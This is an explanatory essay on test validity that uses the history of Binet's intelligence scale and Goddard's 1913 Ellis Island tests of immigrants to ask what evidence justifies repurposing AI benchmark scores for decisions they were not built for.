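# Intelligence tests, AI benchmarks and decisions they were not built for

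## Tests, benchmarks and what validity means

Psychological tests and AI benchmarks both turn performance on a set of tasks into a number. In both fields, people have built a test for one decision and then used its scores for another. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon made a scale in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed special teaching, and Americans later used tests derived from it to rank races and nations. Researchers made many AI benchmarks to compare methods, and benchmark scores now inform AI policy and deployment decisions, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). What evidence would justify using a test's scores for a decision it was not built for?

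In a psychological test, everyone works through comparable questions or tasks, called items, under the same conditions, and a scoring rule turns the answers into a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. For example, it might contain a few hundred multiple-choice science questions, with the percentage correct as the score. Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of scores. The population is the group of people or AI models that takes the test, or about which someone draws conclusions. Repurposing means using scores for a decision or population for which nobody has validated them.

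Test scores usually don't directly measure what people care about. A construct is a quality that a test's makers want to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as scientific reasoning. The number of physics questions answered correctly can be observed, so it is not a construct. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Accuracy at sums can be measured directly, and a high score may well support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but it does very little to support the claim that the model is intelligent.

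Three more terms concern how a score gets its meaning. A norm group is the set of people whose results later scores are compared with. A ten-year-old who comes out "above average" is above the average of the ten-year-olds whom the publisher tested, possibly in another country and decades ago. Criterion evidence shows that scores predict the outcome that matters for the decision, as when applicants with higher marks on an entrance test go on to earn better grades at college. A cut score is the score at which a decision changes. A school that gives extra reading lessons to every pupil who scores under 40 has a cut score of 40.

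### Four uses of a score

Errors in a benchmark matter least when researchers use it to guide their work, because a group misled by one comparison loses only some time. For years AI researchers tested new methods on ImageNet, a large collection of images for a model to classify, and took better results as a sign of general progress. As Salaudeen and colleagues point out, methods that did better on such benchmarks also tended to yield better models for other tasks.

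Describing a single subject requires more of a test. A teacher who reports that a pupil reads like a typical nine-year-old needs a test with a suitable norm group and enough items to give much the same result a week later. An engineer who reports that a model can do a given sort of task also needs enough items for a consistent result, but may need a well-defined body of tasks instead of a norm group.

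Ranking populations adds two conditions. The samples have to represent the groups, and the test has to have measurement invariance, which means that equal ability gives equal expected scores in every group compared. In symbols,

E(score | ability, group) = E(score | ability),

so that once we know a person's ability, knowing the group should not change the score we expect. A mathematics test made of long word problems breaks this condition if a child who has just learned English scores lower than a native speaker who is equally good at mathematics. Note that invariance does not require the groups to have equal averages. It is what allows anyone to read a difference in averages as a difference in ability.

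Factors unrelated to what a test is meant to measure can make scores too low or too high. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), distinguished irrelevant difficulty, such as heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge, from irrelevant easiness, such as a sight-reading exam in which some performers already know the piece. An AI model trained on a benchmark's questions would benefit from irrelevant easiness.

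The remaining use is triggering a decision at a cut score, and here even an accurate prediction may not be enough. The standard reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, guidelines that the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish jointly. The *Validity* chapter of the 2014 edition gives the example of a school district that tests children for kindergarten readiness and keeps out those with low scores. Even if the scores correctly predict which children will cope better with kindergarten tasks, the policy may exclude the children who would gain most from attending. To defend the cut score, the district needs evidence that children below it do better elsewhere than in kindergarten.

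The same feature can make a test valid for one of these uses and invalid for another. The same chapter describes a test for comparing achievement across states. It may properly include material that many schools barely teach, because policymakers want to see what schools neglect. If a state made graduation depend on that test, it would be holding pupils back for not knowing material they were never taught.

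### From the test to the use

Before about 1950, most theorists thought of validity as a fixed property of a test, expressed as a number. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, they judged it by whether scores agreed with other measures. This approach doesn't settle which measures to use, or what to do when they are no better than the test.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described four kinds of validation. Predictive validation means comparing test scores with a later outcome, and concurrent validation means comparing them with an outcome available at the same time. Content validation means showing that the test items fairly sample a defined body of material. Construct validation is for cases where no outcome or body of material adequately defines the quality of interest.

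Their example is a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. If we only want to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations to consider. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The investigator then finds that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. It is this whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, that makes the ambition theory look weak.

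Cronbach and Meehl also saw why test users want constructs. A counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations for which no one has computed a correlation, and a general idea such as anxiety lets the counsellor apply knowledge from old situations to new ones. This is useful, but it also makes tests easy to repurpose. A test that predicts teachers' judgements of pupils has an obviously limited range, but when the same test is called a measure of intelligence, it seems to apply wherever intelligence matters.

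Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American test maker, combined the different kinds of validation into one. Messick treated validity as a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them. Whether that meaning holds for other groups and settings is always an empirical question. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct it is meant to measure, or too broad and pick up something else, and most tests do some of both. Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as part of the evidence, but considered harm to a group a defect in validity only when mismeasurement caused it, and a problem of social policy when the test measured the group correctly.

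Kane's later formulation, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), is probably the most useful one for judging particular cases. It treats validation as checking an argument. The evaluator writes down each step from the answers on the page to the decision, with its assumptions, and asks how plausible each step is. More ambitious claims need more support. Kane wrote that validating the interpretation behind a use does not validate the use, and that rejecting a use does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation. For example, a reading test may measure reading well and still be a bad way to choose plumbers.

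Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objected that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. The objection has some merit, because psychologists can investigate a score's meaning with data, but whether a use is acceptable depends partly on values. Messick had made a similar distinction between scientific questions about a measure's adequacy and ethical questions about its use in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979). The dispute is mostly about vocabulary, since on either view anyone who bases a decision on a score has to defend both the score and the decision.

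The 2014 Standards turned this into professional guidance. The *Validity* chapter calls it a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test", because every proposed use needs its own support. For example, a school that uses a mathematics test to place pupils in courses assumes that they will benefit from the teaching they get there. A school that uses the same test to award diplomas assumes that a pass shows mastery of the curriculum, and a college that uses it for admissions assumes that high scorers will cope with college work. Evidence for one of these assumptions may not support the others.

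Under the guidelines, test developers should also set out the intended uses and populations, and warn against likely misuses. Anyone who uses the scores in a way that nobody has validated must justify that use, with new evidence if necessary. A new study is not always needed, because the combined results of many earlier studies of similar jobs, people and outcomes can be a better guide than one small local study. Earlier studies are less useful the more the new use differs from those they covered, and higher stakes may call for stronger evidence. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people now charged with revising the 2014 edition.

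### The same test in two populations

A change of population can alter what a score means even if the test works exactly as before. Suppose a test catches 90% of the children who need special help and clears 90% of those who do not. A school first gives it only to pupils whom teachers have referred, of whom 30% need help. Then the authorities, pleased with the results, give it to every child in the district, where the figure is 2%. For each 1,000 children tested:

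| | Referred pupils | All pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Children who need help | 300 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 18 |
| False flags | 70 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 79% | 16% |
| Children who need help and get no flag | 30 | 2 |

A child who needs help is nine times as likely to be flagged as one who does not (90% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a child needs help by nine. Among referred pupils, those odds start at 3 to 7 and rise to 27 to 7. Among all pupils, they start at 1 to 49 and reach only 9 to 49. The test wrongly flags 98 of the 980 children who need no help. For 79% of flagged children to need help when all pupils are tested, with the test still catching 18 of the 20 who do, it could wrongly flag only about five.

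Whether the test is useful in the wider population depends on what happens after a child is flagged. If the next step is an hour with a psychologist, 116 interviews will find 18 of the 20 children who need help, which might be worthwhile. If the next step is a transfer to a special class, the district will transfer 98 children by mistake. A respectable overall correlation between scores and need would not have revealed this problem. The *Validity* chapter therefore asks anyone who claims that a given score predicts adequate or inadequate performance to report what happens to people with that score.

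The example also assumes that both 90% figures would hold in the new population, and they may not. The referred pupils who turned out to need no help were already unusual enough to worry a teacher. The test might correctly clear ordinary children more often than it cleared those pupils, or less often if it wrongly flags children from some group that teachers seldom referred. Only a study in the new population would show whether the figures hold.

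### When the score becomes a target

When decisions depend on a test score, test takers, or their teachers, employers or makers, have a reason to chase it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the effect of such targets in monetary policy in the 1970s, when statistical relationships that central banks relied on were breaking down. Oil shocks and inflation could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that policymakers had chosen as targets. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's Law*, recalled remarking at a 1975 conference in Sydney, as a throwaway joke, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's summary, which *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

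Goodhart's law differs from the familiar warning about chance correlations because, as Steele (1999) stressed in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, the regularity may be genuine. It depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a policy that relies on it can change those institutions.

The psychologist Donald Campbell came to much the same view from studying social programmes, and added that the pressure damages the activity as well as the measure. In an experiment in Texarkana that he cited, outside contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be valuable indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value when the scores became the goal. This can happen without cheating, since teachers may give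 more time to the subjects that the district tests and less to the rest.

A validity study done when little depended on a test's scores supports conclusions about scores from that time. Someone who later attaches a diploma, a payment or a licence to the test changes those conditions, and would then have to check again whether high scorers can still do what high scorers in the study could do.

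## Binet and Simon's scale for French schools

France made public primary schooling free in 1881 and compulsory from the age of 6 to 13 in 1882. Children who would once have left early, or never enrolled, were now in class, and some fell years behind. Other European states were also trying to school everyone. The Italian psychologist Sante De Sanctis published intelligence tests in 1905, the same year as Binet and Simon. According to *DeSanctis vs Binet tests* (2022), De Sanctis and Binet both based their work on an idea of "educability", and hoped to help poor children as well as those with mental problems.

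People in France disagreed about who should identify the slowest pupils and where those pupils should be taught. Désiré-Magloire Bourneville, a doctor at the Bicêtre asylum near Paris, wanted doctors to identify them and asylums to teach them. Binet, a psychologist, wanted to keep them in the school system, in small special classes. In October 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the question. Its main rule, according to Binet and Simon (1916), was that no child should leave an ordinary class for a special one without an examination showing that the child could not benefit normally from ordinary teaching. Their account appears in *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, an English edition of their papers published by the American psychologist Henry Goddard. The commission did not decide what the examiners should ask.

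Doctors' existing diagnoses were unreliable. Doctors of the time used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as technical terms, in decreasing order of severity. Binet and Simon cite a physician, Dr Blin, on a child whose four medical certificates read imbecile, idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate. They blamed the examinations more than the vocabulary, because doctors who used the same terms still disagreed about the same child. A doctor who ran an institution might also unintentionally rate children too low on arrival and too high on departure, which would make the treatment look more effective than it was.

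Historians disagree about how far the commission prompted the test. Crump (2021), in *Intelligence Testing*, writes that the French government hired Binet to deal with problems in education. Serge Nicolas and colleagues, in *Sick? Or Slow?* (2013), give more weight to Binet's long rivalry with Bourneville and to the support of a society of teachers and researchers that Binet led. In their account, the test helped psychologists claim a decision that doctors had controlled. *Intelligence test*, an entry in DicoPolHiS, a French dictionary of the history of health, likewise describes the measurement of intelligence as political from the outset. Binet and Simon presented their work as a guide for future examiners, which the commission had not provided, but this does not show that they were ordered to write one. Binet had also been working on mental tests for more than a decade, so the commission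 probably explains the scale's timing and intended use better than it explains the idea.

### From thirty tasks to a mental age

Earlier researchers had mostly tested the senses and simple reactions. The English scientist Francis Galton assumed that people with sharp senses were intelligent, according to Minton's *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level* (1998). The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell measured grip strength and reaction time, among other things, but Crump recounts that the results did not consistently match students' college grades. Binet thought judgment was what mattered. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), he and Simon pointed out that Helen Keller was very intelligent even though she was deaf and blind.

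The 1905 scale had 30 tasks in rough order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In the fourth, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a similar block of wood. Later tasks included explaining what a fork is and making one sentence out of the words "Paris", "river" and "fortune". In the last, the child had to explain the difference between esteem and affection. Binet and Simon took absurd answers as a sign of poor judgment, so examiners gave these answers a special mark and set traps to provoke them, such as asking a child to find the "patapoum", a meaningless word, in a picture.

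Each child took the test alone with the examiner in a quiet room, while a familiar adult sat by silently. The examiner shook hands, chatted, and could offer a sweet to a child who refused to answer, but was not to correct mistakes or give hints. Binet and Simon set a limit of 20 minutes to avoid tiring the child, but their own examinations averaged 40 minutes, and they hoped to reduce this to half an hour. The child had nothing to read or write. Binet also expected some families to try to influence the result. Parents who wanted a child to stay in an ordinary school would praise the child's understanding, and parents who wanted free board and lodging in an institution might teach the child to feign weakness.

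In 1908 Binet and Simon sorted the tasks by age, from 3 to 13, placing each at the age when most of the children they tested could do it. Three-year-olds had to point to their eyes, nose and mouth. Five-year-olds had to copy a square and count four coins, and nine-year-olds had to give change. Thirteen-year-olds watched someone fold a sheet of paper and cut a piece out of it, then had to draw the holes that would appear when it was unfolded.

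A person's mental age is the age at which the average child passes the same items. Binet and Simon usually called it a mental or intellectual "level". In 1908 they set it at the highest age for which the child passed every test but one, and added a year for every five tests passed beyond that. One of their examples is Jean, a nine-year-old who fails two of the tests for age nine and two of those for age ten. The basic rule puts Jean at eight, but Jean passes three tests for age nine and three for age ten, and these six passes add a year, making the final level nine.

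Binet's revision of 1911 was tidier. It had five tests at nearly every level, and added levels for fifteen-year-olds and adults. Each test passed above the highest age at which the child passed everything now counted for a fifth of a year. Suppose that an eight-year-old passes all the tests for age six, then two at seven, three at eight, two at nine and one at ten. That makes eight further passes, so

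mental age = 6 + 8/5 = 7.6 years.

Binet warned that the fraction should not be fully trusted, since it varied noticeably from one examination to the next. When a colleague tested five nine-year-olds twice, two weeks apart, they passed on average a little over two more tests the second time, a gain of about five months in mental age. They had presumably learned what the examiner wanted, and some may have practised.

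The age levels rested on very few children. The 1905 description of normal development drew on about 50, whom teachers had picked as average for their age. In 1908 Binet and Simon checked the new levels on 203 Paris pupils aged 3 to 12, or about 20 for each year of age. The 1911 figures came from two Paris schools, again with about 20 children per age, but only ten seven-year-olds. Suppose three quarters of all Parisian eight-year-olds could do a certain task. In a sample of 20, we would expect 15 to pass, but 13 or 17 would be ordinary, so an item could easily end up at the wrong age. Some items did move between versions, such as repeating seven digits, which was a test for twelve-year-olds in 1908 and for fifteen-year-olds in 1911.

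### What Binet said the scale could not do

Binet wrote in 1905 that the scale did not strictly measure intelligence, because "intellectual qualities are not superposable". Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but nobody can add up judgment this way, or show that the step from a mental age of six to seven is as large as the step from eleven to twelve. The scale gave a ranking, which Binet thought would serve as a measurement for practical purposes. In 1908 he and Simon added that their way of computing the level was arbitrary, and that a different rule would have given quite different results. For example, the two parts of their rule give Jean levels a year apart.

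The result also described only the child's present state. Binet deliberately left aside whether a child's difficulties were inborn or acquired, and whether they could be cured. In 1908 he and Simon repeated that a child who was an "imbecile" today might or might not remain one.

Binet took a stronger position in *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* (1909), a book on education. He attacked thinkers who held that a person's intelligence was a fixed quantity, and called their view "brutal pessimism". He proposed "mental orthopaedics", exercises meant to strengthen attention, memory and will. In one, pupils stood as still as statues, and in another they looked briefly at a group of objects and then named as many as they could. Binet had already helped to introduce such exercises into the special classes in Paris. But to show that they raised intelligence, he would have needed to compare pupils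 who did the exercises with similar pupils who did not, because children could gain several months of mental age just by taking the test a second time.

Binet's view of schooling and background changed. In 1905 he believed the scale completely disregarded what children had been taught. By 1908 he and Simon accepted that results depended on native intelligence, things learned at home, things learned at school, and vocabulary, which children picked up in both places. The 1911 revision dropped reading, dictation and the days of the week, which parents teach. Background still mattered, however. Ovide Decroly and Julia Degand had tested 43 pupils at a private school in Brussels, whose parents were doctors, professors and lawyers, and found them about a year and a half ahead of the Paris norms, with an especially large lead on language tasks. Binet said he could not separate the effects of heredity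 and upbringing. Among 50 pupils at one Paris school, he found no relation between mental level and the family's circumstances, perhaps because the families differed too little.

Binet treated his norms as local. He wanted anyone who got different results elsewhere to consider the examiner's skill and the children's social conditions. He and Simon were stricter about adults. In 1908 they proposed six tests to separate "morons" from normal adults among the working class of Paris and its surroundings, and stated that this cutoff would not be correct for anyone else.

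Binet wanted more than a modest tool for schools. Crump quotes a passage from 1905 in which Binet and Simon looked forward to comparing intelligence by sex, social condition and race. In 1908 they also recommended the scale for judging the responsibility of people accused of crimes, and thought that the army should test recruits. Zipory, in *Intelligence*, argues that the scale already treated intelligence as a fixed individual potential, whatever Binet intended, because it combined many abilities in one number and compared everyone with a norm. A mental age does compare a child with a norm in one number, but nothing in the scale requires that number to stay the same.

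### The evidence for the school use

To select pupils for special classes, Binet and Simon first looked for children who were three years behind in their studies without having missed much school. They did not propose to send every low scorer to these classes. When the records were unclear, the scale helped establish whether a child lacked ability or teaching. Germaine, an eleven-year-old whom one school had turned away, was three years behind in her studies and could barely spell, but she was scarcely a year behind on the scale, which Binet and Simon considered normal.

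They had some evidence that the scale could do this job. When they tested 14 pupils who were three years behind at school, ten were at least two years behind in mental age, compared with only 12 of the 203 ordinary pupils tested in 1908. But the ordinary pupils were all doing schoolwork at the normal level for their age, so the comparison left out many of the doubtful cases. When Binet's colleagues later tested pupils without selecting them by schoolwork, they found larger gaps between mental and actual age.

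The same figures show why it mattered that teachers had already singled out the children. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 pupils belong in a special class, and that the rates from these two small groups hold generally. Testing all 1,000 with a cutoff of two years would pick out about 14 of the 20, along with 58 other children.

In 1911 Binet compared mental level with school standing in about 100 pupils, and found an average difference of only 0.7 years. This is useful concurrent evidence, but it can't show that the scale separated ability from schooling, because a test of schooling would also have matched school standing. Better evidence would come from children whose mental level and school standing differed. Binet reported one such child, a twelve-year-old called Dufour, who had a normal mental level but was far behind after only six months in school. Dufour was soon catching up quickly.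 A study of many such children would have been much more convincing.

The scale also tended to miss inattention, a common cause of failure at school, because an examiner worked with each child individually. In another experiment, Binet had 17 pupils cross out certain letters in a printed text. Those whom teachers called inattentive did much less when left among their classmates than when an examiner sat beside them. Binet and Simon acknowledged that success at school also depended on attention, will and character, which their scale hardly measured.

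Binet and Simon also did not show that low scorers learned more in a special class than they would have in an ordinary one. Justifying the placement required this evidence, as with the kindergarten cut score. They suggested testing children before and after special treatment to see whether it worked, but the papers that introduced and revised the scale contain no such trial.

The scale was still arguably better than what it replaced. Binet or Simon tested 25 children whom doctors had sent to asylums, and found that three had a normal mental level and two were a year ahead. One of the normal children, aged seven, had been certified as an idiot, partly because he could not read or write. A standard second opinion could prevent a bad mistake for a Parisian child already facing removal from class. The evidence for using the score to choose a child's school was much weaker.

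### From mental age to IQ

Binet died in 1911. The following year the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman, who published an American revision called the Stanford-Binet in 1916, multiplied the result by 100:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age.

IQ is mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old with a mental age of eight has an IQ of 80. Binet's first test, the 1905 scale, did not have age levels, although Zipory says it used this division.

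The quotient solved a real problem. Binet and Simon treated a delay of two years as a warning sign at any age, although it is a much larger part of a young child's development:

| Actual age | Mental age | Years behind | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 80 |

The first and last rows also show what a constant IQ means. A child who is one year behind at five and keeps an IQ of 80 will be two years behind at ten. Binet had not followed children for long enough to know whether they develop this way.

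Mental age had already reduced a page of answers to one figure, and the quotient left out the child's age as well. Two ten-year-olds could both score 80, one after failing mostly on vocabulary and the other on memory, and a teacher would have reason to treat them differently. Binet had distrusted records that contained only symbols, and had told examiners to write down the child's important answers in full, along with the family's circumstances and anything unusual about the child's schooling, so that someone else could check their judgment.

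## Goddard's tests of immigrants at Ellis Island

Henry Goddard brought Binet's scale to the United States in 1908, while Binet was still revising it. Goddard directed research at the Vineland Training School for Feeble-Minded Boys and Girls in New Jersey and used the scale to study the children there, according to the biography *Henry Herbert Goddard (1866–1957)*. "Feeble-minded" was the general American term for people with an intellectual disability.

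This use was fairly close to Binet's, but Goddard soon added a new class and a theory of causes. In 1910 he coined "moron", from a Greek word for dull, to describe an adult with a mental age between eight and twelve. The English edition of Binet and Simon's papers has "moron" where they wrote *débile*. Anyone could recognise a severe disability, but a moron might look and talk like other people, so identifying one seemed to require a test.

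Binet had left open what caused low intelligence, but Goddard concluded that it was probably a single trait, inherited in the simple ratios that Mendel had found in peas. According to the Gardner Museum's *Henry Herbert Goddard*, he connected it with crime, poverty and alcoholism, and suggested sterilisation or permanent institutions as remedies. His main evidence was family histories, above all *The Kallikak Family* (1912). The encyclopedia entry *Goddard, Henry H. (1866–1957)* notes that even Cattell, who praised the book's conclusions, criticised its research design. The scale could not show that low intelligence was inherited, because a person could score a mental age of nine either from an inherited disability or from never having gone to school.

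Goddard also tested 2,000 American schoolchildren and reported in 1911 that about 2% were too "mentally defective" to ever look after themselves as adults. A school report quoted in *A Study of the School Inquiry Report on Ungraded Classes* (1914) accepted that this figure "stands or falls with the validity of the scale" and vouched for the scale.

### The 1913 study

In 1912, officials at Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour, invited Goddard to suggest better ways of detecting mental defects. The law required officials to exclude immigrants diagnosed with feeble-mindedness, a "Class A" condition, according to GG Archives' *Medical Inspection Of Immigrants* (1914).

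In an early trial, Goddard's party picked out a young man who looked defective to them and tested him through an interpreter, which gave him a mental age of eight. The interpreter objected that he could not have done the test when he first came to the country. "We convinced him that the boy was defective," Goddard wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Bilingual Is Not Two Monolinguals of Same Age*. The objection deserved more attention because it came from a competent adult who thought he would have failed the test as a new arrival.

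In 1913 Goddard sent assistants to Ellis Island for two and a half months. He chose women because he thought they were better at recognising feeble-minded people by sight, according to WGBH's *It Took a Eugenicist to Come Up With Moron* (2014). He published the results in 1917 as *Mental Tests and the Immigrant* in the *Journal of Delinquency*. The magazine The Survey summarised them at the same time in *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), and Knowt's study notes, *The Journal Of Delinquency*, outline the whole paper.

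The Vineland staff wanted to know whether people trained in work with the feeble-minded could spot them in a crowd, and whether mental tests would work on immigrants. For the first question, they picked 39 people who looked feeble-minded (20 Italians and 19 Russians). For the second, they chose four groups of "average" immigrants. All had travelled in steerage, the cheapest class. Government doctors had already removed everyone they recognised as defective, and the staff then passed over anyone who was obviously intelligent.

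| Group | People chosen | Children under 12, left out of the percentages | Share classed as feeble-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 35 | 5 | 83% |
| Hungarians | 22 | 0 | 80% |
| Italians | 50 | 2 | 79% |
| Russians | 45 | 1 | 87% |

The staff gave nearly all of the Binet-Simon scale, De Sanctis's questions, and several tests in which people fitted wooden blocks into holes or frames. They used interpreters for every group except the Jews, whose examiner spoke their language. An adult needed a mental age of a little over eleven to count as normal, a cutoff that Goddard took from the psychologist Samuel Kohs. Of the 30 Jewish adults, three scored as normal, two as borderline and 25 as feeble-minded.

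The scale also classed 94% of the Italians and all of the Russians picked by sight as feeble-minded. This is weak support for the staff's judgment, because the table shows the same result for about four in five Italians from the average group.

### What went wrong

The study could not show how common feeble-mindedness was in any nation. Steerage passengers were not a random sample of their countries' people, and the staff hand-picked subjects from those who remained after two rounds of removals. The groups were also very small. Even if the 22 Hungarians had been a random sample, the margin of error around their figure would run from about 60% to about 90%. That range includes the figures for the other three groups, so the study gave no basis for ranking the four.

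But selection probably explains only a little of the result, and the larger problem was the intelligence scale. Suppose the staff had passed over one immigrant in five as obviously intelligent, and none of those passed over was feeble-minded. Including them would lower a rate of 80% to 64%, still 32 times the rate Goddard had found in American schools.

Goddard's own list of failed questions makes it fairly clear that the results depended partly on language and experience. Only 40% of the immigrants could make a sentence from "Philadelphia", "money" and "river", the American version of Binet's sentence task, and some may never have heard of Philadelphia. Half could draw a design from memory, but many had never held a pen or pencil. Only 40% could repeat six digits, and Goddard noted that number words are longer in some languages, since "four" has three syllables in Russian. Many did not know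 the date, but Russians were used to a different calendar. Sixty per cent defined common objects only by their use, such as saying that a horse "is to ride", and so failed a question for nine-year-olds.

A Russian farm worker could fail all these questions without being less able than an American who passed them, so the scale almost certainly lacked measurement invariance. Binet had seen a milder form of the problem in the results from Brussels and warned against using his Paris cutoff for adults anywhere else.

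Goddard thought he had dealt with the language problem. The Jewish group, tested without an interpreter, did about as well as the others, so he inferred that the interpreters had done their job. That follows only if the four groups were equally able to begin with, which nobody knew. It also has no bearing on whether the questions were fair, since even a perfect translation doesn't supply the knowledge needed to answer a question about Philadelphia.

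### Goddard's adjustments and doubts

Goddard expected readers to find the result impossible, and admitted that he had the same reaction. But he wrote that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity." He then made an easier scale from the questions that at least 75% of the immigrants had passed, and by this standard about 40% still counted as feeble-minded.

Judging immigrants against other immigrants was reasonable, and closer to Binet's view that norms are local, but it could not measure how many were disabled. Up to a quarter of the group had failed each question Goddard kept, so some people were bound to do badly on the new scale. If someone built a scale for engineers in the same way, using harder questions, some of them would fail too.

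Goddard then worried that the new standard was "too low for prospective American citizens." That is a different concern from whether the immigrants had a disability. How much a country should demand of newcomers is a political matter, and Goddard could not settle it by changing the questions on the scale.

The share of people classed as feeble-minded depended heavily on where Goddard drew the line. Of 148 people who took the scale, only two reached a mental age of twelve, so his original upper limit for a moron would have included nearly everyone. Kohs's cut score gave about 80%, and the easier scale about 40%. Other testers had the same problem. In *Social Attitudes* (1931), the criminologist Edwin Sutherland cited a 1917 report on 100 women in a reformatory. Between 34% and 100% of them counted as feeble-minded, depending on which of nine methods the examiner used.

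Evidence of how the immigrants fared later could have helped to choose between these standards. Two years after the tests, the Vineland staff looked for 50 of the immigrants. They found two and heard about three more, and all five were doing well. One, whom Goddard called R. D., had a mental age of between seven and eight. She had worked for over a year as a chambermaid at a military academy and then in a private home, and people described her as honest, reliable and industrious, though obstinate and slow to understand. Goddard argued that five cases could not overturn his standard. That was fair, especially as people with steady jobs may have been easier to trace, but he had no comparable evidence to support the standard.

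Goddard also had an explanation for immigrants who succeeded, under which even a steady job did not count against a diagnosis of moron. By the definition he used, a moron could earn a living in favourable circumstances but could not compete on equal terms with others. Goddard argued that immigrants avoided real competition because they took work nobody else wanted.

Goddard asked whether the immigrants' low scores came from heredity or deprivation, and thought deprivation more likely. The immigrants had come from poor surroundings, and only 4.5% of the inmates of institutions for the feeble-minded had foreign parents. He reasoned that a hereditary defect would have produced many more. If he was right, the immigrants' children would be of average intelligence, given a decent upbringing. The 4.5% figure is weak evidence, because it also depends on which families sought a place in an institution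 and which ones got it, but it led Goddard away from the hereditary theory he had built at Vineland.

### How later writers used the figures

The psychologist Leon Kamin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the percentages famous in the 1970s and 1980s as examples of prejudice in early mental testing. Shorter retellings tend to omit the sample. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, cites Kamin and says an "expert" of the time considered 80% of "the Hungarians" and 87% of "the Russians" feeble-minded. WGBH gives 40% and keeps the word "tested", but does not explain that this figure came from the easier scale. As early as 1917, The Survey mistakenly described the 30 Jewish adults as Russians.

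Critics of the popular account point out that Goddard explicitly declined to estimate the rate of feeble-mindedness among immigrants in general, or even in the four groups. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein made this correction in a 1983 article on intelligence tests and the 1924 Immigration Act. The dispute had already reached *American Psychologist*, where Samelson, in *H. H. Goddard and the immigrants* (1982), tried to clarify what the data represented.

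The correction is right about the percentages, which describe about 150 hand-picked people, and anyone who quotes them should say so. But Goddard did make a claim about immigrants in general. He thought that including the obviously intelligent would reduce his figures only slightly, because there were so few of them. He also wrote that the average third-class immigrant was of low intelligence, perhaps of moron grade. His sample supported this generalisation no better than it supported the exact rate, which he had disclaimed.

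### The government doctors' tests

Goddard's staff were visitors at Ellis Island. Doctors of the US Public Health Service examined the immigrants whom officials might turn away. One of these doctors, Mullan, described the procedure in *Mental Examination of Immigrants* (1917). Steerage passengers walked in line past two doctors, who asked many of them a simple question or gave them a sum to do. If someone seemed stupid or inattentive, a doctor chalked an X on the person's coat. About nine in 100 went to a second room for more counting and adding and a puzzle with cubes. The doctors then held one or two of the nine for a full examination, which could take from a day to a week.

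Howard Knox, who worked on the island from 1912 to 1916, devised the cube test. The examiner tapped a row of four cubes in a certain order and the immigrant copied the taps, so the test needed hardly any language. Knox warned in 1913 that the usual intelligence tests could make a foreign peasant look like a moron, and that most would show average intelligence if asked about life at home.

The doctors also changed their sums to suit the person. A northern Italian girl who seemed to have had some schooling might have to add 14 and 14, an illiterate man from southern Italy 8 and 8, and a Greek woman 6 and 6. This was a sensible response to the problem Goddard had underestimated, but it relied on the doctors' impressions. Mullan thought almost every "race" had its own way of reacting, and that an Englishman who answered like an Irishman would arouse suspicion. Some of Knox's other puzzles still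 used children's finishing times as the standard for adults.

The doctors did not reject Goddard's aims. In a 1915 article quoted in Scientific American's *Challenging the Immigrant*, Knox wrote that the tests were for sorting out immigrants who might burden the state or have children who would need care in institutions. Checking such predictions would have required admitting people who failed and seeing how they got on, but the law required officials to send them back. The Public Health Service's 1918 manual for inexperienced officers described its methods as the ones the service's doctors had found most useful.

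Far fewer people failed these examinations than failed Goddard's. Knox reported testing more than 4,000 people suspected of being mentally defective in 18 months and certifying about 400 as such. If these were the people held for a full examination, the doctors certified one or two of every 1,000 arrivals. GG Archives' *US Faces Great Eugenic Problem* (1917) gives a similar national figure for 1914, when 1,247 people were excluded as mentally defective, about one in 1,000 of that year's 1.2 million immigrants. Some modern accounts merge the two sets of tests. For example, Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Time Will Tell* says every Ellis Island immigrant took Knox's Feature Profile Test, a puzzle of a face, but the doctors gave such tests only to people they already suspected.

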